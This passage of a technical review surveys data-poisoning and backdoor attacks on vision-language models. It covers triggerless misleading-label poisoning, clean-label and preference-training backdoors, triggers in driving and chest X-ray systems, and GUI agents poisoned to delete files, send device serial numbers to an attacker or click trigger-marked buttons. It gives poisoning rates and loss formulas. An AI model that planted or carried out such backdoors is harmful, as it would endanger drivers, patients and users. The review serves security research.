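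The text also has to state the intended idea clearly. A caption for a picture of a salad might list the ingredients without mentioning health. Xu and colleagues therefore used a language model to rewrite the captions to emphasise the idea while still matching the picture.

### Mistaken politicians and warning lights

The study had four tasks. The first two involve a wrong label, and the other two a misleading judgement.

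| Photographs that users upload | What the attacker wants the model to describe |
|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden |
| A car's "check engine" light | A low-fuel light |
| Hamburgers and fries | Healthy, nutritious food |
| Children playing video games | An activity that is good for physical health |

The clean training set contained 3,500 images with detailed descriptions. Xu and colleagues added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs for a task, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the mixture for one pass, and tested it on 200 new photographs. For the first two tasks, they counted an answer as a success if it named the false label without mentioning the true one.

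With 30 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, it succeeded more than 95% of the time for Trump and more than 80% for the warning light. It also worked when the researchers worded the question in several ways that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data.

An attacker could compute the altered pictures for 50 pairs in a little over an hour, at an average of 86 seconds each. However, the 3,500 clean pairs were general image descriptions, and probably few of them showed Trump or a "check engine" light. If a company's data included many correctly captioned images of the attacker's subject, they would counteract the poison, and 50 pairs might not be enough.

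### Persuasion as a target

Users are less likely to spot a wrong answer when they want the model's judgement, such as whether a meal is healthy, than when they upload a photograph of a famous politician they may already recognise. Xu and colleagues call the food and video-game tasks persuasion attacks because the model has to produce a plausible explanation as well as a false label.

No fixed phrase marks success in these tasks, so another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged whether each answer contained the false message. It agreed with human raters on 99% of the 270 answers checked in each task. The raters also scored the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence and relevance to the picture. Answers from the poisoned models remained coherent and relevant, with a small drop in relevance in the food task.

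The published examples may explain that drop. When asked about a picture of a hamburger and fries, one poisoned model replied that the food was healthy because it consisted of fresh vegetables such as tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. Another answer mentioned broccoli. These answers describe a different meal instead of arguing that hamburgers are healthy, and anyone looking at the photograph could notice the mismatch. A video-game example was more insidious because the model correctly recognised the activity, then praised it for improving reflexes and hand-eye coordination. The survey measured the quality of such answers, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

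The success rates for video games overstate the poison's effect, because a model fine-tuned only on the clean data already described the activity as good for physical health in about half of the test images. Xu and colleagues interpret this 50% rate as neutral, and conclude that the attack can also shift a model on subjects where it starts out neutral. But the clean model may not have been neutral, because it could have described gaming as healthy for some kinds of picture and not for others.

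### Ordinary scores, other models and compressed images

Xu and colleagues report that, on two standard question-answering tests, models trained with up to 200 poisoned pairs scored about the same as a model fine-tuned only on the clean data. With 20 poisoned pairs, the average scores for the four tasks ranged from 59.36 to 59.48 on GQA and from 56.23 to 56.41 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

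An attacker may not know which encoder the victim will use. To test this, the researchers computed the altered pictures with the encoders of two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and used them to poison LLaVA-1.5. The attack was weaker but still usually worked, and adding more poisoned pairs made it more successful in every case except the food task with pictures computed using MiniGPT-v2's encoder. This loss of strength matters less for companies that build on open models, because an attacker can download the right encoder.

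The method works on MiniGPT-v2 as well as LLaVA-1.5. When the researchers made the pictures with MiniGPT-v2's own encoder and poisoned that model with 50 pairs, success rates were above 50% on all four tasks.

Routine image processing did not reliably stop the attack. Randomly resizing and cropping the pictures during training did not stop it on any task. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, stopped it on one task out of four. Success rates rose on all four when the attacker allowed for compression while computing the pictures. The section on finding poisoned data and repairing models covers filters designed to detect poisoned data.

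### The failure with cars and bananas

*BackdoorVLM* tested Shadowcast with about 1% of the data poisoned and found a 0% success rate at replacing "car" with "banana" on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The paper plausibly attributes this to the two concepts being too different. Two politicians in suits, two dashboard lights or two plates of food look more alike than a car and a banana do. The pixels of a banana photograph may need to change by much more than 3% before the encoder represents it as something like a car.

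The benchmark also differed from the original study in ways that could have caused the failure on their own. Its data for this task included correctly described photographs of cars, meant to stop the model from saying "banana" when no trigger was present. This is useful for a backdoor, but it directly counteracts an attack that has no trigger and is supposed to work on every car. The benchmark also used half as many optimisation steps to alter the pictures, though each step was larger, and it trained the whole language model and the projector, whereas Xu and colleagues used LoRA.

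The 0% result shows that an attacker cannot expect the method to make any object pass for any other without further work, but it does not show which of these differences mattered. It does not contradict the original findings, since the benchmark did not repeat any of the original tasks. It is also not evidence that newer models are safer, because LLaVA-1.5 is the model on which the attack first succeeded.

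Another experiment casts doubt on whether the two concepts must be closely related. *CBV* used Shadowcast as a comparison method in a task that replaced people with dogs, and reports success rates of 56% to 58% for captions and 63% to 66% for question answering across four models. That experiment used a poisoning rate of 5% and counted an answer to a triggered image as a success if it contained the target word. Because of these differences, its results cannot be compared directly with the 0% result, but Shadowcast may still work on some pairs of quite different concepts.

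### Clean-label samples with a trigger

*CBV*, released in May 2026, combines correctly matched pairs with a trigger. It argues that Shadowcast is not a clean-label attack, because Shadowcast's attacker writes new texts for the images. Under *CBV*'s stricter definition, the attacker may change only the images, not the existing captions.

The disagreement is mostly about what the attacker controls. An attacker who contributes new pairs to a dataset can write the captions, and a reviewer who checks only whether each picture matches its text would accept both kinds of sample. The stricter rule helps an attacker who tampers with a well-known dataset, because comparing its captions with the originals would reveal no difference.

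The trigger in *CBV* is a faint pattern that can be added to any image. *CBV* uses CLIP, a public model that scores how well images and texts match, to search for a pattern that makes images match their own captions as badly as possible. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, then redraws the most important part of a correctly captioned picture. At each step, CLIP steers the result towards the features of a picture that contains the trigger. The finished picture still looks natural and keeps its caption, but training on it links the trigger's features to the words in that caption.

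At a 5% poisoning rate, models used the word "dog" in 84% to 88% of captions for triggered pictures of people and in 84% to 86% of answers to questions about them, depending on the model. Five older clean-label methods, designed for classifying images or videos, never exceeded 15%. Four attacks with mismatched captions reached about 88% to 95%. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, similarly observes that clean-label backdoors are generally weaker but harder to notice.

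*CBV* needs more poison than Shadowcast did in its most successful tasks. On LLaVA-1.5, its success rate was about 60% at a 2% poisoning rate and close to 80% at 4%. It also reduced ordinary performance more than the paper's phrase "nearly no degradation" suggests. LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 131.2 to 121.1, and its question-answering accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.9%. The losses on Qwen2.5-VL were smaller, at 3.7 points for captions and about one percentage point for question answering.

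Unlike Shadowcast in the car and banana test, *CBV* succeeded with unrelated concepts. It replaced cars with jellyfish in 84.3% of captions and 80.3% of answers, and five other pairs, including broccoli and motorcycles, also gave rates above 80%. The trigger may be part of the reason, because a model can learn to say "car" for ordinary cars and "jellyfish" for cars with the pattern, so correctly captioned cars in the training data do not contradict the poison. The drawback for the attacker is that someone has to add the pattern to each picture that the model should misdescribe, since an ordinary photograph no longer produces the false answer.

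To hide its changes, Shadowcast limits how much each pixel can change, whereas *CBV* allows larger changes within one region as long as the picture looks natural. *CBV* presents example images in which Shadowcast's noise is visible against plain backgrounds. However, it used a "perturbation rate" of 0.1 for the methods it compared. If this rate is the limit on pixel changes, it is about three times the limit that Xu and colleagues used, which would make the noise easier to see.

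### Matched pairs in preference training

A more recent attack again uses no trigger. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, poisoned direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of fine-tuning in which every example contains a better and a worse answer, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. A poisoned example might show a photograph of Biden with "Biden" as the better answer and "Trump" as the worse, a ranking that a reviewer would agree with.

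Jian and Yang calculated how training on each example would change the model's weights, rather than matching the encoder's vectors. They altered the pixels so that this change would also favour the false answer on photographs of Trump. This requires the weights of the whole starting model, whereas Shadowcast requires only the encoder. Many companies start from open models, so an attacker could often obtain these weights.

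The researchers used Shadowcast's photographs of the two politicians to poison Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer and smaller model than LLaVA-1.5. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the model identified Trump as Biden in 79.8% of unaltered test photographs. It still recognised Biden 86.0% of the time, compared with 88.5% after clean training. When random pixel changes replaced the computed ones, the attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time, so adding correct examples about Biden was not enough to cause the error.

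Matching the encoder's vectors, as Shadowcast does, succeeded only 12.5% of the time in the same experiment. Trump and Biden are the pair on which Shadowcast had done best, so using closely related concepts does not guarantee success when the model and the type of training change. The gap was even wider for traffic lights, where Shadowcast's approach made the model call a red light green in 2.2% of test photographs, compared with 98.0% for Jian and Yang's attack.

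## Driving advice and chest X-ray reports

Researchers have tested poisoned fine-tuning in driving systems that use a VLM for advice and in assistants that describe X-rays. A single wrong answer from either could injure someone, and mistaking a red light for a green one while driving can kill. The main attack in each area is training-level.

### A red balloon as a trigger

In some experimental driving systems, a VLM takes in the camera image and recommends an action in words, such as slowing down, which conventional software turns into steering and braking. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents BadVLMDriver, an attack that makes the VLM recommend sudden acceleration or braking when a chosen everyday object is in view. The attacker is an outside supplier who fine-tunes the VLM before the car company receives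 it. The object's appearance in the street can then trigger the attack without anyone tampering with the car or its cameras.

The researchers started with 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Image-editing software added the trigger object to each scene, and a language model rewrote the VLM's normal advice so that it recommended the dangerous action. Training then paired each altered scene with its unaltered version, for which the target answer was whatever the VLM had said before the attack. The loss combines the two:

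$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\sum_{\text{altered scenes}}-\log p(\text{dangerous advice})\;+\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{unaltered scenes}}-\log p(\text{original advice}).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the dangerous advice receives.

The two versions of a scene show the same street, traffic and weather, so only the added object reliably indicates the target answer. If the model began to recommend acceleration on every wet road, for example, the loss would rise on the unaltered wet-road scenes. The model already gives the original advice a high probability, so the second term mostly preserves its ordinary behaviour.

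When the researchers left out the unaltered scenes, the model gave the dangerous advice on 96.3% to 100% of ordinary images. This shows that the attack needs clean examples, but the researchers did not test whether clean images unrelated to the altered ones would also work. The wording of the advice also mattered. When every poisoned answer used the same handwritten sentence, the model gave the dangerous advice on 34.9% to 82.7% of ordinary images.

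*BackdoorVLM* classifies BadVLMDriver as a data-level attack. This is partly justified because, with $\alpha$ at one half, the loss is equivalent to ordinary training on an equal mixture of clean and poisoned examples. However, an outsider would then have to supply half of the training set, and Ni and colleagues did not test the much smaller shares that an outsider could plausibly contribute.

### Success rates for five objects and two models

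The researchers tested the attack on another 1,000 nuScenes images. The table gives the percentage of altered scenes in which the model recommended the dangerous action.

| Object | LLaVA-1.5, brake | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Balloon | 80.4% | 89.5% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Football | 70.5% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
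| Rose | 67.6% | 70.1% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 64.7% |

The averages are 74.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and 67.2% for MiniGPT-4. Ni and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 learned the attack better because its language model was trainable, while MiniGPT-4's was frozen. They did not test this by freezing LLaVA-1.5's language model too, and the two models differ in other ways. MiniGPT-4 was more vulnerable than LLaVA-1.5 when the trigger for acceleration was a football or a fire hydrant.

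The same editing software added the objects to the training and test images, so the models might have learned to recognise traces of the editing. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5 also recommended sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, some taken by the researchers and some found online. The exceptions tended to be cluttered scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

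Alongside the 92%, Ni and colleagues report that the model recommends sudden acceleration 0.3% of the time when there is no balloon, which they call the false activation rate. They describe the 0.3% as a result on real-world data, but in their detailed results it is the rate for ordinary nuScenes images, and their main table lists 1.1% for the same object and action. Even 0.3% might be too high for the backdoor to stay hidden. At that rate, a car that asked for advice once a second would get about 11 recommendations an hour to accelerate suddenly for no reason, and road testing would probably expose that.

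Ni and colleagues also do not report how often an untampered model gives the same advice when shown the same objects. The lack of this control matters little for acceleration, which no model should recommend near a pedestrian, but it matters more for braking, because a traffic cone in the road can be a good reason to brake.

### Text advice and actual driving

Ni and colleagues scored the model's written advice on still images, without driving a vehicle or running a simulator. In a complete system, other software might block a command to accelerate towards a person. The VLM would also receive a new image a moment later, but the balloon would probably still be in it, so the advice might not change.

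An open-loop test of a driving model scores one decision against a fixed scene, while a closed-loop test lets the model keep reacting as the car moves. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), which did not involve poisoning, used both kinds to study driving models that fail to avoid obstacles. The failure persisted in closed-loop tests, where adding a stationary vehicle to 24 simulated scenes raised the rate of front collisions from about one in four runs to about four in five. Repeated decisions therefore do not automatically correct a bad one. However, these models output a path for the car rather than written advice, so a closed-loop test of BadVLMDriver would be needed to find out whether its advice causes crashes.

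### Reflections, graffiti and a vanishing cyclist

A driving model can also do harm by answering too slowly. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a faint reflection, like one from a windscreen, as the trigger. The poisoned answers were correct but began with a long, irrelevant passage, which was a funny story or a notice about a software update. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaMA-Adapter, on questions about driving scenes, with 10% of the training images poisoned.

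This attack was much less reliable than BadVLMDriver. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 45.8%, depending on the model, the passage and the object in the reflection. More poison raised the rate greatly, for example from 2.9% at a 5% poisoning rate to 70.9% at 20% for a bicycle reflection on LLaMA-Adapter. These figures need some caution because the paper gives identical results for the story and the update notice at every poisoning rate except 10%, which suggests that it reports some runs twice.

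The study measured answer length and did not test driving. In one example, the average answer grew from 176.7 words to 228.8 when the reflection was present. The added delay could matter if the car waits for the whole answer, but a system that already waits for 177 words is unlikely to be using them for split-second decisions. A simple cap on answer length would also limit the harm.

The claim that poisoned models keep their ordinary performance is better supported for LLaMA-Adapter, whose overall score stayed between 56.7 and 57.7 in the main experiment, than for Qwen2-VL, whose score varied from 27.4 to 53.6.

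Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) present a newer attack in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*. Its two triggers, used together, are graffiti on a wall and an instruction translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. At poisoning rates from 2.5% to 10%, the attack succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on two small driving models and almost never activated on clean inputs.

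Most of this success came from the translated instruction. On the smaller model, graffiti alone succeeded 30% of the time on average and the translation alone 85%. On the larger one, graffiti alone succeeded 11.7% of the time and the translation alone 95%, which was higher than the 90% average for both triggers together. *BackdoorVLM* reports a similar dominance of text over images. If the carmaker sets the instruction, an attacker in the street can supply only the graffiti, so the graffiti-only rates are the relevant ones.

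Wang and colleagues also conclude that the backdoor improves ordinary performance, but their results are mixed. On the smaller model, a word-matching score rose from 62.0 to between 63.5 and 65.5, but the CIDEr caption score fell from 3.20 to about 3.07.

The test set was probably very small, because every individual success rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 triggered inputs. If there were 20, a measured rate of 75% would be compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%.

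Poisoned data can also affect a car's planned path without changing any text. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a model that predicts the next frames of a driving video. They poisoned 5% of its fine-tuning clips so that an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet disappeared from the predicted frames. A separate planning model, trained only on clean data, used these predictions to plan the car's path. In 86.2% of triggered tests, the rider vanished and the planner had the car keep going when it should have slowed or stopped. The attack is more realistic than BadVLMDriver in one respect, because the attacker only adds data. Like the other attacks, it was tested on recorded scenes.

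### Changing one word or adding a sentence

BadVLMDriver rewrites the model's recommendation, whereas *BadToken* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to alter as little of the answer as possible. In *BadToken*, the attacker is a developer who publishes a poisoned model or offers it as an online service. The attack can replace one chosen word with another, such as "red" with "green", which *BackdoorVLM* classes as concept substitution. This changes nothing if the normal answer does not contain the first word. The attack can also add text after the normal answer, such as a web address or a drug recommendation, which *BackdoorVLM* classes as malicious injection.

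Training minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{embedding}}.$$

The first two terms are the usual poisoned and clean ones. BadToken adds the third because it also trains the vision encoder, which most fine-tuning leaves unchanged. Changing the encoder could disrupt how the language model processes images, so this term keeps the converted image vectors close to those of the original model.

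Each term had a clear effect in at least one test. Without the clean term, the model replaced the word for 90% of images that had no trigger. Without the embedding term, the replacement attack still worked, but one measure of caption quality fell from 5.63 to 1.37. Replacement succeeded 98% of the time with a trainable encoder but only 26% with a fixed one.

On LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded on average in 97.4% of captions for replacement and 99.6% for addition. It succeeded less often in question answering, averaging 65.2% for replacement and 28.2% for addition. Yuan and colleagues suggest that long additions fit poorly with the short answers typical of that task.

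A small change to the text can be easy to notice. When the attack replaced "apple" with "elephant", one caption described a "lush green elephant tree filled with ripe elephants". Swapping "red" for "green" is far more dangerous because the result still makes sense. In a test with 50 images of red traffic lights, the poisoned model called the light green every time the trigger, a 50 speed-limit sign, was present, and never without it. Again, the test scored only the description, and no car acted on it.

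### The X-ray test

For the medical test, Yuan and colleagues selected 2,000 images from a public chest X-ray dataset and used GPT-4 to write a description of each. They trained the model to add a recommendation for an invented medicine called "badtoken" when the image contained an "L", which radiographers often use to mark the patient's left side. They then tested it on 50 images.

The model added the recommendation for 49 of the 50 images with the mark (98%) and for one of the 50 clean images, a false activation rate of 2%. The original model never recommended the medicine.

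Fifty images leave a lot of uncertainty, especially about the false activations. The highest plausible rate $p$ is the one at which a test of 50 images would produce no more than one false activation only 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{50}+50p(1-p)^{49}=0.025.$$

This gives $p\approx 10.6\%$. A similar calculation puts the lower limit at about 0.05%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. In 1,000 clean X-rays, the poisoned model might recommend the medicine less than once or more than 100 times. A model with the lower rate could pass a hospital's checks, while one with the higher rate would almost certainly fail them. The uncertainty in the success rate matters less, because any rate in its interval, from about 89% to 99.9%, would be dangerous.

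Yuan and colleagues repeated some of their tests on everyday photographs with up to 1,000 images, and the results barely changed. That makes it less likely that their small test sets were misleading in general, but they did not repeat the X-ray test.

They attribute the one false activation to the difficulty of distinguishing the trigger from the background of an X-ray. Alternatively, the clean image may already have contained a similar mark. A rarer mark would hide the attack better, because if ordinary X-rays often carry an "L", the backdoor will activate often and anyone who tries the model on a few real images will see the strange recommendation.

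The test also gives little evidence of whether the attack would fool a doctor, who would question a medicine called "badtoken" but might miss a real drug at the wrong dose. GPT-4 wrote the training descriptions, so success means only that the model added the sentence, not that the rest of its report was medically accurate.

### An independent rerun of BadToken

*BackdoorVLM* retested BadToken on LLaVA-1.5, with a small noise patch as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. It compared BadToken with ordinary LoRA training on poisoned data. Both methods trained all parts of the model.

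| Behaviour | Method | Caption score | Question-answering score | Success with trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Ordinary LoRA | 119.4 | 72.4 | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Refusal | BadToken | 112.0 | 65.6 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| "Car" to "banana" | Ordinary LoRA | 119.1 | 72.4 | 21.1% | 12.8% |
| "Car" to "banana" | BadToken | 111.9 | 65.1 | 25.7% | 20.3% |

BadToken's clean scores were about seven points lower than those of ordinary poisoning, even though its extra loss terms are meant to protect normal performance. For refusals, its attacks also succeeded no more often than ordinary poisoning. Word replacement barely worked, as the trigger raised the rate of "banana" answers by only about five points.

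BadToken's loss alone cannot explain the failure at word replacement, because ordinary LoRA training of the whole model failed in much the same way. When the benchmark applied LoRA only to the language model and projector, replacement succeeded 82.3% of the time with the trigger and never without it. Training the vision encoder was therefore unnecessary in the benchmark and may have been harmful, although it helped greatly in the original study.

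The rerun kept BadToken's original loss weights but used the benchmark's own data, trigger and other training settings. Different settings might have given better results, and Yuan and colleagues did not test refusal. The rerun does not disprove their results, but it shows that attacks of this kind do not always leave ordinary scores intact. Anyone with a properly fine-tuned model for comparison could see a seven-point fall in question answering.

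### Other evidence on medical images

*BAPLe* (2024) attacked medical models that match images with text labels. It used prompt learning, which trains a small set of added inputs to the text encoder and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The attacker computed the trigger, a faint noise pattern, during the same training. The poisoned model behaved normally on clean images and gave the attacker's chosen label when the noise was present. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in a medical model without changing its main weights, but choosing a label is simpler than writing a report.

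Studies of medical text offer only indirect evidence. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* fine-tuned GPT-4o on poisoned data for three medical tasks and found that its scores on general medical exams were similar to those of models trained on clean data. However, for a task about drugs, the score on an exam based on research papers was 61.2% after poisoned training and 67.7% after clean training.

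Some attacks on medical systems that handle images do not involve training. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) altered the reference documents that a model looks up when it answers, for example by changing a normal X-ray report to mention a mildly enlarged heart. Removing the false documents would stop that attack.

Medical datasets may be easier to poison because they are often small. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, an analysis of security risks, says specialised collections typically contain 10,000 to 50,000 images. In a set of 10,000, 250 poisoned images make up 2.5%. That is between two rates tested in *BackdoorVLM*, where a small patch almost always failed at 1% and often worked at 5%, but those experiments used everyday photographs. None of these medical studies establishes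 how many poisoned X-rays an outsider would have to add to a hospital's data to corrupt its reports.

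## Agents that operate phone and computer screens

Most of the models described so far produce text that a person or another program still has to act on. A screen agent acts directly, by operating a phone or computer much as a person would. Researchers also call it a GUI agent, after "graphical user interface". It works in a loop:

1. The agent's software takes a screenshot and passes it to a VLM, together with the user's goal and a list of earlier actions.
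2. The model chooses the next step, such as opening the search box, and locates that box in the screenshot. Researchers use the term grounding for locating the element that an instruction refers to.
3. The model writes a short command. This can be a click at certain coordinates, some text to type, or a tool call, which runs a program in the background.
4. The software carries out the command and takes a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model reports that the task is complete.

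Some agents use one model for all of this. Others use a planning model to describe the element to click and a separate grounding model to turn the description into coordinates.

A wrong caption does harm only if somebody relies on it, but a misplaced click can accept a contract or open a malicious advertisement before the user notices. The agent then continues from the changed screen. An extra command may be worse, because it can run in the background while the user's task appears to go normally.

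### Scoring steps and scoring tasks

Most studies test agents on recorded tasks by showing the model a screenshot and comparing the action it proposes with the recorded one. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures for this comparison. The type match rate is the share of steps where the model chooses the right kind of action, such as a click instead of a scroll. The action match rate also requires the right details, such as the correct text or scrolling direction. A click counts as correct if its distance from the recorded position is within 14% of the screen's width. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, that allows an error of about 151 pixels, which could be enough to hit a neighbouring button.

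Grounding accuracy, a narrower metric, measures how often the model finds the element named in an instruction, not whether clicking that element is sensible.

All three measures score single steps, so they overstate how well agents complete whole tasks. Test tasks in AndroidControl, a collection of recorded tasks from 833 Android apps, have about 5.5 screens on average. If errors were independent, an agent with an action match rate of 75.8% would get every step right in $0.758^{5.5}\approx 22\%$ of tasks, and one with a rate of 61.1% would do so in about 7%. *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored both steps and tasks. One of its unpoisoned agents matched 62.1% of steps but completed only 12.0% of tasks without an error.

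### Harmful commands inside ordinary tasks

Cheng and colleagues poisoned the AndroidControl data on which they fine-tuned OS-Atlas-Base-7B, an open model built for operating screens. This is the final task data, from which the model learns to be an agent. Their trigger has two parts, a phrase in the user's goal and a condition that arises while the agent works. Both occur in normal use, so a user can activate the backdoor by accident. The study includes three harmful commands:

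- If the goal mentions an app and the agent has already scrolled, the agent deletes the contents of a folder.
- If the goal contains "search for" and the screen is loading or shows a pop-up, the agent opens a web address chosen by the attacker.
- If the goal mentions a shopping cart and the agent has reached a certain step, the agent emails the phone's model, Android version and serial number to the attacker.

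After the extra command, the agent is supposed to return to the user's task and finish it.

The poisoned model wrote the exact harmful command in 100% of triggered steps when it received both the overall goal and an instruction for each step, and in 99.8% when it received only the goal. On AITZ, another set of recorded phone tasks, the rate was 99.7%. Most other models gave similar results, but on Qwen2-VL-7B the command to send device information succeeded only 73.3% of the time in one test.

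These rates count commands the agent wrote in response to recorded screens, so they do not show that a phone would have run them. The agent in the study uses a general command format that can call background tools, but control software that accepts only clicks, typing and scrolling would reject a command to delete a folder. The study also scores single steps, so it does not show how often the user's task would have finished after the interruption.

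The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time only at poisoning rates above 5%, and was much weaker at 0.1% and 1%. The main experiment used 10%, but it is unclear from the description whether this means 10% of all steps or 10% of the steps that meet both trigger conditions. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect results, because nine out of ten steps that met both conditions would then have taught the model the normal action.

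### The damage from older text triggers

Cheng and colleagues also tried two older methods designed for text models. One puts a fixed sentence before the user's goal, and the other rewrites the goal with an unusual sentence structure. Both noticeably reduced the model's performance on ordinary tasks. The table shows the results on AndroidControl when the model received an instruction for each step.

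| Training | Type match, clean | Action match, clean | Action match, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 97.0% | 75.8% | – |
| Fixed sentence | 74.6% | 61.1% | 99.8% |
| Sentence structure | 72.5% | 59.8% | 70.1% |
| *Hidden Ghost Hand*, ordinary loss | 95.9% | 74.4% | 99.9% |
| *Hidden Ghost Hand*, with added loss | 96.1% | 76.4% | 100.0% |

The researchers blame a conflict in training between learning the attack and keeping the ordinary behaviour. To reduce it, they added a contrastive loss, which acts on the model's internal vectors. It pulls together the vectors of steps with the same trigger and pushes them away from those of clean steps and of steps with other triggers. The idea is that a model that represents the situations very differently can learn a new response to one without disturbing its response to another. The paper combines the two losses as

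$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine-tuning}}.$$

The main experiment sets $\lambda$ to 1, which would remove the fine-tuning loss from this formula. Training without that loss would not teach the model to produce the attacker's commands, so the experiment must have combined the losses differently.

The contrastive loss accounts for little of the improvement over the older methods. Without it, the action match rate on clean steps was 74.4%, two points lower. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the new triggers or from how the researchers built the poisoned data. The older triggers may do more damage on clean steps because they stay in the goal throughout a task, while the new ones apply only at certain steps and the other steps teach the normal action. The study did not test this. Text triggers do not always cause this much damage,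 since those in *BackdoorVLM* reduced question-answering performance far less.

*Hidden Ghost Hand* assumes a dishonest AI provider that controls both the data and the training. But the attack worked almost as well without the contrastive loss, when it is just ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data. An attacker who could only supply data might therefore succeed, if the victim accepted enough of it.

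The paper's figure of about 1% for the loss in ordinary performance is accurate for AITZ and for AndroidControl with step-by-step instructions. The loss was larger when the model received only the overall goal, with type match falling from 86.0% to 82.9% and action match from 61.0% to 59.3%. Scrolling had the largest drop in that test, with type match falling from 85.6% to 70.8%. A user might notice that the agent often failed to scroll, but probably wouldn't suspect a backdoor.

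### Clicks that go to the trigger

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, poisoned an earlier stage of training. Before a model learns whole tasks, developers often train it on grounding, or locating elements on a screen, using screenshots paired with descriptions of elements and their coordinates. Ye and colleagues added a small square of visual noise to some of these screenshots and replaced the correct coordinates with those of the noise, leaving the descriptions unchanged. The model learned to give the position of the noise, whenever it was present, as the location of any element it was asked to find.

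One attack poisoned 6,551 examples, 10% of the grounding data. On ScreenSpot, a grounding test covering phones, websites and desktop computers, the poisoned Qwen2-VL-7B chose the trigger's position 94.8% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a model trained on clean data. Without the trigger, its grounding accuracy was 78.7%, close to the clean model's 79.0%. The attack succeeded in 97.9% of desktop tests even though the grounding data contained only websites and phone screens.

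An attacker could put the noise in a product picture, a profile photograph or a video thumbnail. In one example, an agent searching eBay for a MacBook normally ignored the cookie notice, but clicked "Accept All" when the noise was on that button. This kind of harm needs no special tool, so restricting the agent to clicks and typing would not prevent it.

### Survival after later fine-tuning

To turn the poisoned grounding models into agents, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned them on clean task data using LoRA, then tested the resulting agents on phone and web tasks. They also built agents without further training by using GPT-4o as the planner and a poisoned model for grounding. The table gives the share of triggered steps in which the agent acted at the trigger's position, with ranges where there were several sets of tasks.

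| Test | 2B, whole model poisoned | 2B, language model only | 7B, whole model poisoned | 7B, language model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding, before fine-tuning | 94.1% | 77.2% | 94.8% | 88.4% |
| Phone agent, after clean fine-tuning | 72.5–75.0% | 8.8–16.8% | 86.0–91.4% | 50.0–60.9% |
| Web agent, after clean fine-tuning | 90.9–94.0% | 14.3–53.0% | 97.0–98.4% | 79.1–82.9% |
| GPT-4o planner, web | 82.2% | 37.6% | 87.5% | 56.6% |
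| GPT-4o planner, desktop | 39.0% | 20.3% | 41.6% | 24.1% |

The behaviour survived clean fine-tuning well when the poisoned training had changed the vision encoder. Poisoning the encoder alone worked about as well as poisoning the whole model. Much of the effect disappeared when the poisoning had changed only the language model, especially in the smaller model. For comparison, agents built from clean grounding models acted at the trigger's position in at most 6.1% of steps after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned agents with fully poisoned grounding had ordinary step success rates within 2.5 percentage points of the clean agents'.

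Further grounding training on clean data gave a similar result. When the backdoor was only in the language model, clean data equal to 30% of the original data reduced the attack success rate from about 80% to 40%. When the backdoor was in the vision encoder, even 50% had little effect. Ye and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, which updates all of the agent's original weights, and they acknowledge that it might erase the backdoor. The question of whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor also applies to robot control models.

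The results with GPT-4o show that a trustworthy planner does not prevent the attack, because the grounding model can send the click elsewhere even when the planner correctly describes the button to press. The attack's lower success rate on desktop screens may be due to their high resolution, because shrinking a large screenshot to fit the model also shrinks and distorts the trigger.

*VisualTrap* is a data-level attack, but its most durable version depends on the victim training the vision encoder.

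### Screen agents in 2026

Newer models do not seem to resist these attacks. In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on AndroidControl with 10% of the training steps poisoned. They made five versions with different image triggers, including an icon in the corner, a pop-up banner and a faint pattern over the whole screen. Depending on the version, the agent clicked a fixed position, clicked the trigger itself, or typed the attacker's text.

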